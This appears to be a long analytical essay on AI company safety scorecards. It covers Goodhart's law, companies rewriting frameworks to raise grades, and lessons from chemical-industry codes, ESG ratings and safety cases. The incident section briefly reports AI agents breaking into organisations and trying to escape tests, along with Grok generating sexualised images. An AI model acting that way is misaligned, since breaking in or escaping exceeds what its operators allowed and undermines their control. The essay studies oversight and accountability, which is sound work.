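xAI has the worst entry. The Future of Life Institute cites an analysis by Bloomberg that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X over one day. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI at first blamed users. Eleven days later it announced technical restrictions, but journalists found that people could still make such images in the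 separate Grok app. The reviewers gave xAI an F for the domain.

Several of the other entries are allegations that no court has decided. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that the company had removed safeguards in the months before his death. Google settled a group of lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots and faces another over its own chatbot, Gemini. Google says that Character.AI, which former Google employees founded, is a separate company and that Gemini repeatedly referred the user to a crisis line. A New Mexico jury did reach a verdict against Meta, with $375 million in penalties, but for endangering children and misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Meta had tried to keep its AI chatbots out of that trial.

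The number of entries doesn't explain the grades. OpenAI has five, more than any other company, and got a C. Mistral's only entry is the theft of its own source code, yet it got an F, apparently because its models did badly on the safety benchmarks. ChatGPT also has far more users than Mistral's products, so more people could come to harm from using it. Some incidents are on record because the company looked for them. Anthropic's first entry concerns a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who used its coding tool against about thirty targets and got into a few. The public knows about that largely because Anthropic investigated and published a report. By contrast, outside researchers discovered DeepSeek's incident, an unprotected database with over a million records, and the company never replied to them.

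The institute has also treated similar disclosures differently. It lists the ROME case, which Alibaba's researchers described in their own paper, but none of the seven cases that METR took from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, the model the institute assessed. Those cases may have been too minor to count as serious harm, but the institute doesn't explain its threshold.

Harms to users are a weak guide to catastrophic risk, though other parts of the record on those harms may be more useful. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm would do nothing to contain an agent trying to get out of a test, and a model that makes abusive images may not be capable enough to help anyone build a biological weapon. Grades for harm to users also don't match the record of agent break-ins. Anthropic got the best grade for Current Harms, but its agents broke into three organisations, while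 xAI got an F and has no such break-in on the institute's list.

How companies respond to warnings may carry over better to catastrophic risk. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. The company considered the warning but decided not to contact the police and banned the account instead. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI defended its decision at first, then apologised and loosened its rules for going to the police. In the Hugging Face case, an internal team gave a warning in late May, but it didn't reach the leaders who needed it. Both cases concern whether a company acts on what its own staff notice, which would matter just as much if the danger were catastrophic. Two cases at one company aren't enough to establish a habit, and rivals may have ignored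 similar warnings that never became public.

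## How companies respond to being graded

A company that wants a higher score can strengthen its safeguards or rewrite its documents, and rewriting is usually cheaper. If most companies rewrite, scores will rise while the risk stays the same, and the scorecard will become a worse measure the more people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the 1970s.

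### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and says he never expected people to use it seriously. Most people now quote Strathern's 1997 version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

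Goodhart noticed that the people who set a target also want to show that it has been met, so they may go easy on manipulation they can see. Graders face a mild form of the same temptation, because a rise in scores, like the Transparency Index's jump between its first two editions, looks like a success for them as well as for the companies.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably reached it first. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a schools programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors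 taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what pupils knew and lesson time went to the wrong things.

Campbell also compared Chicago's voting figures with its census. People trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. By the same reasoning, a safety scorecard may be fairly reliable as long as nothing depends on it. That may not last, because legislators have started to require safety frameworks, and SaferAI wants regulators and investors to use its ratings.

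### Four ways for a score to come apart from safety

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to group together as Goodhart's law. Two of them can make a scorecard misleading even if no company tries to cheat.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law arises when a score equals true quality plus random error. Picking the highest score then also favors companies whose error raised their score. Suppose that companies' true safety averages 20 points, that half the variation in scores comes from error, and that one company scores 34. The best estimate of its true safety is 27, halfway back to the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems in building AI systems, describes this variant as apparently the easiest to correct, since a reader can use Bayes' rule to mark high scores down. But the reader has to know how large the error is,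 and SaferAI publishes no agreement rate that would help estimate it.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the score tracks quality within the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. SaferAI's scores run from 8% to 34%, and within that range a fuller framework may well go with better risk management. A company could reach 54% by copying its rivals' best clauses, but nobody has seen a company operate at that level. Its staff might not be able to follow a policy assembled from a dozen others.

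The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when whoever is in charge acts on a measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. No law required Anthropic to publish a safety framework in 2023. Concern about catastrophe was probably one reason the company both wrote the document and took precautions, so having a framework was some evidence of caution. California now requires large developers to publish one, so companies without that concern will have one too. The requirement may be worthwhile for other reasons, but having a framework is now much weaker evidence of caution.

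The fourth variant is adversarial, meaning that someone with different goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, after which people bred cobras to collect it. A company that wanted a good grade with little effort could go down SaferAI's published list of 65 criteria and write a clause for each. SaferAI still has good reasons to publish the list, because honest companies can learn from it and readers can check the marks.

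When companies work to raise their scores, the damage depends on the gap between the score and the real goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, where it harms the goal. They prove that the strong version is favoured when very large gaps are not vanishingly rare. For scorecards, a very large gap would be a company with an exemplary policy document and almost no safeguards behind it. If customers or regulators watched that company less closely because of its grade, the grade would increase the risk.

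### Where the effort goes

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this fear can be justified even when teachers respond strongly to pay, because rewarding one task draws attention away from the others.

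A company facing a scorecard chooses how to divide staff effort between drafting policies and working on safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of effort spent on drafting earns 2 points, while a unit spent on a safeguard earns 5 points if the grader can verify the safeguard and nothing otherwise. If the probability of verification is v, a unit spent on safeguards earns 5v points on average, so safeguards earn more than drafting only when v is above 0.4.

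| Chance that the grader can verify (v) | Ten units on drafting | Ten units on safeguards | A company that wants points chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 points | 5 points | Drafting |
| 0.3 | 20 points | 15 points | Drafting |
| 0.4 | 20 points | 20 points | Either |
| 0.6 | 20 points | 30 points | Safeguards |

At a v of 0.3 the company builds no safeguards, even though a verified safeguard earns two and a half times as many points as drafting. In practice the switch from drafting to building would be more gradual, because the first pages of a framework earn more points than the last. A company that dislikes uncertainty would also wait until v was somewhat above 0.4 before switching, since the points for drafting are certain.

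Suppose a company's own reasons to build safeguards, such as avoiding break-ins, add 1 point per unit of effort. With no scorecard, the company would put all ten units into safeguards. With a scorecard and a v of 0.1, safeguards are worth 1.5 points a unit and drafting is worth 2, so the company moves everything to drafting. This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong version, in which the company would have been safer ungraded. The break-even point is now a v of 0.2. If the company's own reasons were worth more than 2 points a unit, the scorecard couldn't draw any effort away from safeguards.

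SaferAI's rating gives a company the same marks for describing a safeguard as for having one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers see benchmark results, which companies can't produce by writing policies, but they can't verify the security of model weights either.

The model assumes that drafting and building compete for the same effort, which is only partly true. A policy team writes the framework and engineers build the safeguards, so a few extra weeks of drafting would hardly slow the engineers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that giving hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure work to different people reduces the distortion. Drafting and building more likely compete for senior managers' attention. If a better document brings managers a better grade, they have less reason to approve an expensive safeguard.

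In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for the tasks that compete with it, and in some cases a fixed wage with no bonus is best. By this reasoning, a grader who could verify safeguards only a fifth of the time would have to cut the reward for drafting from 2 points to below 1, again assuming that the company cares only about points. The cut would also give companies less reason to disclose more. The alternative is to verify safeguards more often, which requires inspectors or auditors with access to the company.

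### What companies have done

G42 is the clearest example of a company getting help from its grader, because SaferAI helped to write its framework. SaferAI discloses this in footnotes but does not say how much it helped. G42 ranked third overall because of its governance score of 38%, which was second only to Anthropic's. It averaged just under 20% on the other three dimensions, and on those alone it would have ranked fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

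SaferAI's criteria come from an approach to risk management that its researcher Siméon Campos published with colleagues. G42's advisers and its graders therefore probably had the same idea of what a good framework contains, so G42 could have scored well without trying to game the grading. But its best marks were for things that take little time to write. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% each for its risk committee, outside audits, channels for staff to report problems, and plans to share information with governments and industry.

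Those promises are also fairly easy to check. G42 committed to an outside audit of its compliance every year and to internal reports on its capability tests at least every six months. If an auditor confirms after two years that G42 has done both, SaferAI's help will have changed what G42 does. Until then, the score is evidence only that SaferAI gave G42 good advice. SaferAI could remove most of the doubt by having outsiders score any company it has advised.

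Most of the other changes that SaferAI recorded lowered scores. Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the research. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. In August xAI published the final framework without the thresholds. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them.

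The order of events looks bad for xAI, but the thresholds may have been too low, and a company that learns its thresholds are too low should change them. xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a consequence. Some thresholds remained. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR updated in December 2025, still counted xAI among the companies with capability thresholds and noted that its framework made heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. Both accounts can be true if xAI kept some numerical limits and removed the ones that Grok 4 had passed.

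Google DeepMind made similar changes. An earlier version of its framework set one threshold for AI research at roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of progress, and the newer version refers only to "historical rates". The company replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model by comparing the extra risk with that of competitors' models. OpenAI had earlier dropped a workstream for identifying new kinds of risk, work that SaferAI's rubric rewards.

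A company tailoring its framework to SaferAI's rubric would not have made any of these changes. They are only weak evidence that companies ignore graders, because xAI and Google DeepMind made theirs before SaferAI's paper appeared and could have been responding, at most, to its earlier ratings. Still, the changes are better evidence that companies were responding to other pressures than that they were chasing a score. Goodhart's law applies when companies are under pressure to score well, and so far a low mark from SaferAI seems to do a company very little harm.

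### Firm wording and legal risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is another source of pressure on companies. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets penalties for developers that fail to publish the required documents, report incidents, or comply with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general enforces it. In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators say they aim to increase transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. They left each company to decide most of what its framework promises.

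A company can therefore break the law by promising a lot and falling short, but a vague promise is much harder to break. SaferAI's rubric instead rewards firm promises, scoring "we will" higher than "we may consider". The invented sentences below show how these two pressures affect a single commitment.

| Clause in a framework | Effect on a SaferAI-style score | Exposure under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
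| "Outside experts will test every model before release." | High | One missed test is a breach |
| "We may invite outside experts to test models." | Low | Almost none |
| "A committee will decide whether outside experts should test each model." | Good for governance, low for testing | A breach only if the committee fails to decide |

The third clause is attractive to a company that faces both pressures, because it commits the company firmly to a procedure but only loosely to a result. Real frameworks show some of this pattern. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for setting out how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. But most use discretionary language about pausing, and the median score for measures against models that escape human control was 6%. Stelling and colleagues offer another explanation, that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but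 nobody yet knows how to control such models. Both explanations are probably partly true.

METR quotes xAI's framework as outlining thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A framework worded that way seems hard to violate. SB 53 didn't cause the wording, since xAI published the framework a month before the governor signed the bill, though the company's lawyers may have anticipated the law.

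The fine of up to $1 million is also too small to explain much, since Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round. Companies probably worry more about investigations and lawsuits, where a firm promise they had broken would be useful evidence against them. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and reply that frameworks are meant to create accountability. That is a reason for companies to be specific, but their lawyers may still advise them to write less.

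Companies can also respond by writing two documents. Anthropic says its December 2025 compliance framework is part of how it meets the requirements of SB 53 and similar rules in New York and the European Union. SaferAI instead graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

Keeping the compliance framework separate may be good for safety, since a company can then set ambitious goals in another document without risking a fine each time it misses one. But it makes the grade harder to interpret. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, which no court seems to have decided, then SaferAI scored promises the state can't enforce and left out the ones it can. A company could use the same arrangement to earn points for firm wording in one document while limiting its liability in the other, though nothing suggests Anthropic did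 this to raise its score. A grader could address this by scoring both documents and reporting the lower mark for any commitment on which they differ.

### The cost of declaring a threshold

Firm commitments can also distort what a company reports about its own models. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to have an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger burdensome commitments, which could have misled the public about the risk.

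The incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose it would eventually cost a company 100, in lawsuits, lost trust and harm, if it failed to declare a threshold that its model had crossed. If the required safeguards cost 20, the company should declare once it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed. If declaring instead triggers a pause that costs 70, it will wait until the chance is 70%. With evidence that leaves the chance at 50%, the company would declare in the first case but not in the second.

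Anthropic has described roughly this kind of evidence, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its announcement of the new policy doesn't mention a temptation to stay silent, and the company says it erred on the side of caution by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. That is consistent with the model, because Anthropic says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Nobody has seen what it would have done at the higher levels, where it thought the requirements might be impossible to meet alone.

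Anthropic considered keeping the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as against the spirit of the policy. A rubric that scores whether a safeguard is described, not how good it is, might well have given the loose version a good score. SaferAI also calls for companies to commit to pausing when they can't meet their own controls, a promise that makes declaring a threshold very burdensome.

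The argument identifies a real problem, but dropping the pause is only one way to solve it. Under the policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the decision rested with people whose own company would have to pause. Outside evaluators could make that decision instead, and the company could keep its promise to pause. Anthropic's new Risk Reports let the company call the overall risk unacceptably high without committing itself to stop. That removes much of the reason to hide bad news, but it also removes much of the company's obligation to act on it.

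### Telling better practice from better drafting

A company that writes its policy to please a grader may still end up safer, because a manager may have to carry out what the policy says, and staff can point to it when they want more resources. Anthropic wanted its own policy to work this way, as an internal "forcing function". It says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons, and that some other companies then adopted similar filters.

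This is the best evidence for the innocent reading, but it comes from Anthropic itself, which wrote the policy before any of the scorecards existed. The policy also tied the safeguards to the release of a model, so ignoring it would have been awkward. A clause that a company copies from a rival to gain a few points may not be tied to anything the company needs to do, and nobody may be responsible for it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

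Outsiders could look for several signs that would tell the two apart.

| What to observe | If practice improved | If only the text improved |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that the grader had not published | Scores rise on these too | Scores rise only on the published criteria |
| Budgets, staff and tools | They change around the same time as the text | They stay the same |
| A commitment that becomes expensive | The company keeps it, even if a release slips | The company rewrites or reinterprets it |
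| Engineers named as responsible | They can describe what they do differently | They have barely heard of the clause |

Outsiders can usually see only the third sign. xAI's removal of thresholds that its model had passed suggests a change in written policy rather than in practice, though it could also have been an honest correction. On the second sign, the classifiers suggest a change in practice, because Anthropic had to build something. To check for the first sign, a grader could keep a quarter of its criteria secret for a year, though this would make it less open about its own methods.

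### Regrading a rewritten framework

A more direct way to find out how far drafting moves a score is to rewrite a framework, leave the company's practice alone, and grade it again. Researchers wouldn't need any company's cooperation. They could take six of the twelve frameworks, remove the names, and prepare three versions of each:

- The original text.
- A clarified text, with the same commitments in plainer and fuller wording, plus anything relevant that the company has already published elsewhere.
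- A borrowed text, which adds the best clauses from other companies' frameworks.

Graders who didn't know the experiment's purpose would then score the texts on SaferAI's 65 criteria, and no grader would see two versions of the same framework. With two graders for each text, the experiment would need 2,340 scores, three times as many as SaferAI produced. It would also show how often graders agree, which SaferAI's study doesn't.

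The clarified version would be the most informative. Anthropic's score is 16 points above the median, so if clearer wording alone added 12 points, most of that lead could come from drafting. If it added only 2, SaferAI could reasonably claim that style has little effect on its scores. The borrowed version would almost certainly score higher, because the rubric gives credit for the presence of a clause, so the test there would be whether graders notice clauses that contradict each other or that the company plainly couldn't carry out. Researchers could give the same texts to a panel like the Future of Life Institute's to see whether the rewording affects scores less when experts also look at incidents and test results.

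Some graders would recognise OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework even with the name removed, so the researchers should ask them to guess the company and publish how often they were right. The experiment would also make rewriting a framework look less burdensome than it is, since a real company that published the borrowed clauses might have to comply with them under SB 53.

Regrading would show how easily a company could raise its score by redrafting its framework, but not whether companies do so. A grader could test that by randomising its advice. SaferAI suggested an improvement with each of its 780 scores. In a future round, it could send each company suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the criteria and hold back the rest until the following year. If the companies' next frameworks improved more on the criteria with suggestions, the advice would be the likely cause. Inspectors with access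 to a few of the companies could then check whether practice had improved on the same criteria. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because companies could still act on SaferAI's earlier suggestions for the withheld criteria.

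## Older industries where grades can be checked against harm

Regrading a framework would show how much drafting affects its score, but checking whether the score reflects actual safety requires a record of harm. The AI industry's record is short and depends heavily on who discloses, but older industries have better ones. Chemical plants report their toxic emissions to the US government, regulators publish the penalties they impose on companies, and police record who dies in which car. Researchers have compared such records with pledges, ratings and safety measures. Grades based on documents mostly matched the records poorly, although one study of chemical accidents suggests otherwise.

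### The chemical industry's voluntary codes

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning.

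Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, was much like today's frontier safety frameworks. Its codes told companies which functions and staff to have in place but set no limits on pollution, so each company chose its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year, the chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to verify it. A board member of the industry association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor implementation.

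King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members' plants became cleaner faster than other companies' plants. They used emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant on the difference:

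relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. This method kept a company from looking bad just because it was large or made products that are dirty to manufacture.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved significantly more slowly in the simpler of two statistical models, but not in the one that controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox hesitate to say that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it didn't speed it up. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990, though members' rate of improvement did not increase.

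King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They also acknowledge that their models explain little of the variation between companies, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

Emissions are also a different kind of harm from the disaster that prompted the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents instead, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, and found a much more favourable result. Because companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, they used regulators' pressure on companies over pollution as a factor that would push companies to join without directly affecting accidents at their plants. By this method, membership prevented 2.99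 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. The percentages also seem inconsistent. A cut of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants, or 69.3%, implies a rate of about 4.3 without the programme. For the narrower group of accidents the codes most directly targeted, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report a cut of 5.75, or 85.9%, which implies a rate of about 6.7. A subset can't be more common than the whole, unless the two estimates apply to different sets of plants. Still, both methods found fewer accidents among members, and accidents are closer to catastrophic risk than routine emissions are. One possible reason for the contrast with emissions is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while its emissions mostly harm the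 neighbours. If so, AI companies may be more likely to keep commitments that protect their own systems, such as securing model weights, than those that mainly protect others.

The industry later added outside checks. When a student newspaper reported King and Lenox's findings, an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). In 2005 Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 member and non-member facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*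 (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but the two results are discouraging for the idea that certification will make AI companies' promises reliable.

Responsible Care did seem to help chemical companies' reputations. An accident at one company had often damaged others, because the public didn't distinguish between them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

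Of all the cases here, this one has commitments that work most like the AI industry's, but researchers can measure less in AI. Nobody collects annual figures on how much catastrophic risk each AI company produces, and a study of a dozen or so companies would be too small to detect effects that King and Lenox needed 1,500 companies to look for.

### ESG scores and compliance records

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon showed that ESG raters disagree with one another. In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) compared ESG scores with companies' legal violations and carbon emissions.

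One study compared 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 other funds run by the same managers. The ESG funds held companies with higher ESG scores, but the share of their holdings in companies that had broken labour laws was almost four percentage points higher than at the other funds. They also held companies with larger indirect carbon footprints, but their share in companies that had broken consumer protection laws was about two points lower.

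Raghunandan and Rajgopal then examined how companies' scores in two widely used sets of ratings, KLD and Asset4, were related to how much the companies disclosed, emitted and paid in federal penalties. Each set contained more than 8,500 yearly company scores.

| Change at a company | KLD score | Asset4 score |
|---|---|---|
| It discloses more ESG information of any kind | Rises a little | Rises |
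| It discloses its direct carbon emissions | Rises | Rises |
| It emits less for each dollar of revenue | No clear change | No clear change, or a slight fall |
| It pays less in federal penalties | No clear change | No clear change |

A company could therefore raise its score by publishing its emissions, however high they were. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that companies with more to hide may have the strongest reason to publish the kind of material raters reward.

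Their model mostly compares each company with itself in other years. It can show that a score doesn't respond when a company's penalties go up, but it is much weaker evidence on whether companies that break the law year after year score lower than law-abiding ones. The results for the funds suggest that the scores don't separate these companies well either. MSCI, the firm behind the KLD ratings, says that one aim of its ESG ratings is to measure how resilient a company is to financially relevant risks, which isn't the same as treating workers well. As with SaferAI's rating, part of the problem is that readers take a score to mean more than its publisher claims.

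Raghunandan and Rajgopal also studied a 2019 pledge in which the Business Roundtable, a group of leaders of America's largest companies, said that a corporation should deliver value to all its stakeholders and not only its shareholders. *Do socially responsible firms walk the talk?* (2024) reports that the signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and had higher carbon emissions. The peers were companies of similar size in the same industries, and the signatories didn't change their behaviour in the short period after signing, according to an earlier summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2021). ESG scores nonetheless ranked the signatories as more stakeholder-oriented.

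These findings apply fairly directly to AI scorecards, because AI graders, like ESG raters, rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's index even gives credit for signing statements. But the volume of disclosure affects SaferAI's ratings less than it affected the ESG ratings, because SaferAI scores what a commitment says and would give a long, vague framework a low mark. Federal penalties are also an imperfect measure of harm, since they count only the violations that regulators discover and punish.

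### Safety cases and audits

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. Two years earlier, contractors were finishing a safety case, a written argument that the Nimrod was safe enough to fly.

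Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took nearly four years and charged more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Those responsible signed it off during a slide presentation. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, as Haddon-Cave recalled in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

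A grader with a checklist might have given the Nimrod's safety case good marks, because the document existed, it listed hazards, experts had written it and somebody had approved it. The grader would have found the problem only by checking what the air force had done about each hazard, or by talking to the people who maintained the fuel pipes.

Haddon-Cave listed twelve common faults of military safety cases. Several apply to any safety document a company writes for outside readers. Authors gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe, and left the finished document unused. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was sound. Civilian industries had similar problems. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train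 crash in London that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was actually happening.

The Nimrod crash is a single accident, and Haddon-Cave's inquiry existed only because of it, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. His review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, states that a safety case prepared with proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when operators help to write them and keep them short. He also wanted the military to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to slides from Britain's military aviation regulator, UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

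Operators in several hazardous industries, including petrochemicals, have to submit a safety case to their regulator, but Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight.

For AI companies, the Nimrod is most useful as an example of a written procedure that people followed but that didn't work. Google DeepMind's framework also relies on safety cases. AI companies have an advantage over the Ministry of Defence because they mostly write their own frameworks. Their job is harder, though, because AI researchers still disagree about how a model might escape its developer's control, while engineers in 2004 knew that fuel burns when it touches a very hot pipe.

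Audits are the usual remedy for safety that exists only on paper, but they can have the same fault. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) note that relatively little research has examined how well safety audits work. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), a companion paper on audits and the fixes that follow them, they argue that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems", with much of the effort going into paperwork and little into operational hazards.

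*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) identified five recurring failures in audits of workplace safety systems. Workers had no say, staff produced paperwork only for the audit, managers pursued the audit score instead of safety, people confused the audit criteria, and auditors lacked independence or skill. Blewett and O'Keeffe concluded that auditing had become a ritual. This kind of research doesn't compare accident rates at audited and unaudited companies, so it can't show how much good the average audit does. For AI, the study is a warning about reviews that check only procedure, such as Anthropic's yearly one.

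### Outcome measures that misled

Measuring safety by counts of harm instead of documents can still miss catastrophic risk. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. BP then appointed an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel visited the sites, interviewed staff, surveyed the workforce and reviewed company records. It reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

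Most recorded injuries come from slips, falls and accidents with tools. A refinery can reduce them with handrails, gloves and stricter ladder rules, none of which stops a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. The injury count was probably a fair measure of everyday safety, but BP mistakenly used it to measure the risk of a major accident. The panel also criticised BP's audits for concentrating on whether the required management systems were in place and paying too little attention to whether they worked.

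The Baker Panel investigated one company, so its report doesn't show that injury rates and major accidents are unrelated everywhere. It is still relevant to AI because companies have far more data on everyday harms, such as abusive images or bad medical advice, than on agents that escape a test. xAI and Anthropic already rank very differently on these two kinds of harm.

Publishing a measure of the right harm can still have bad effects, as it did with heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for named hospitals and surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They found that hospitals and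 surgeons became more selective about whom they operated on. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm overall, at least in the short run.

A hospital can lower its death rate without improving its surgery by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2.0%, and ten people go without an operation that might have saved them. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are helps only if the published adjustment includes everything the surgeon can see.

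AI companies can similarly choose which models to release, submit to outside testers or use only internally. A grader who counted incidents involving released models would give them a reason to keep the riskiest ones in-house, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The parallel is limited because a surgeon who turns a patient away withholds a benefit, while a company that declines to release a dangerous model may be doing the right thing.

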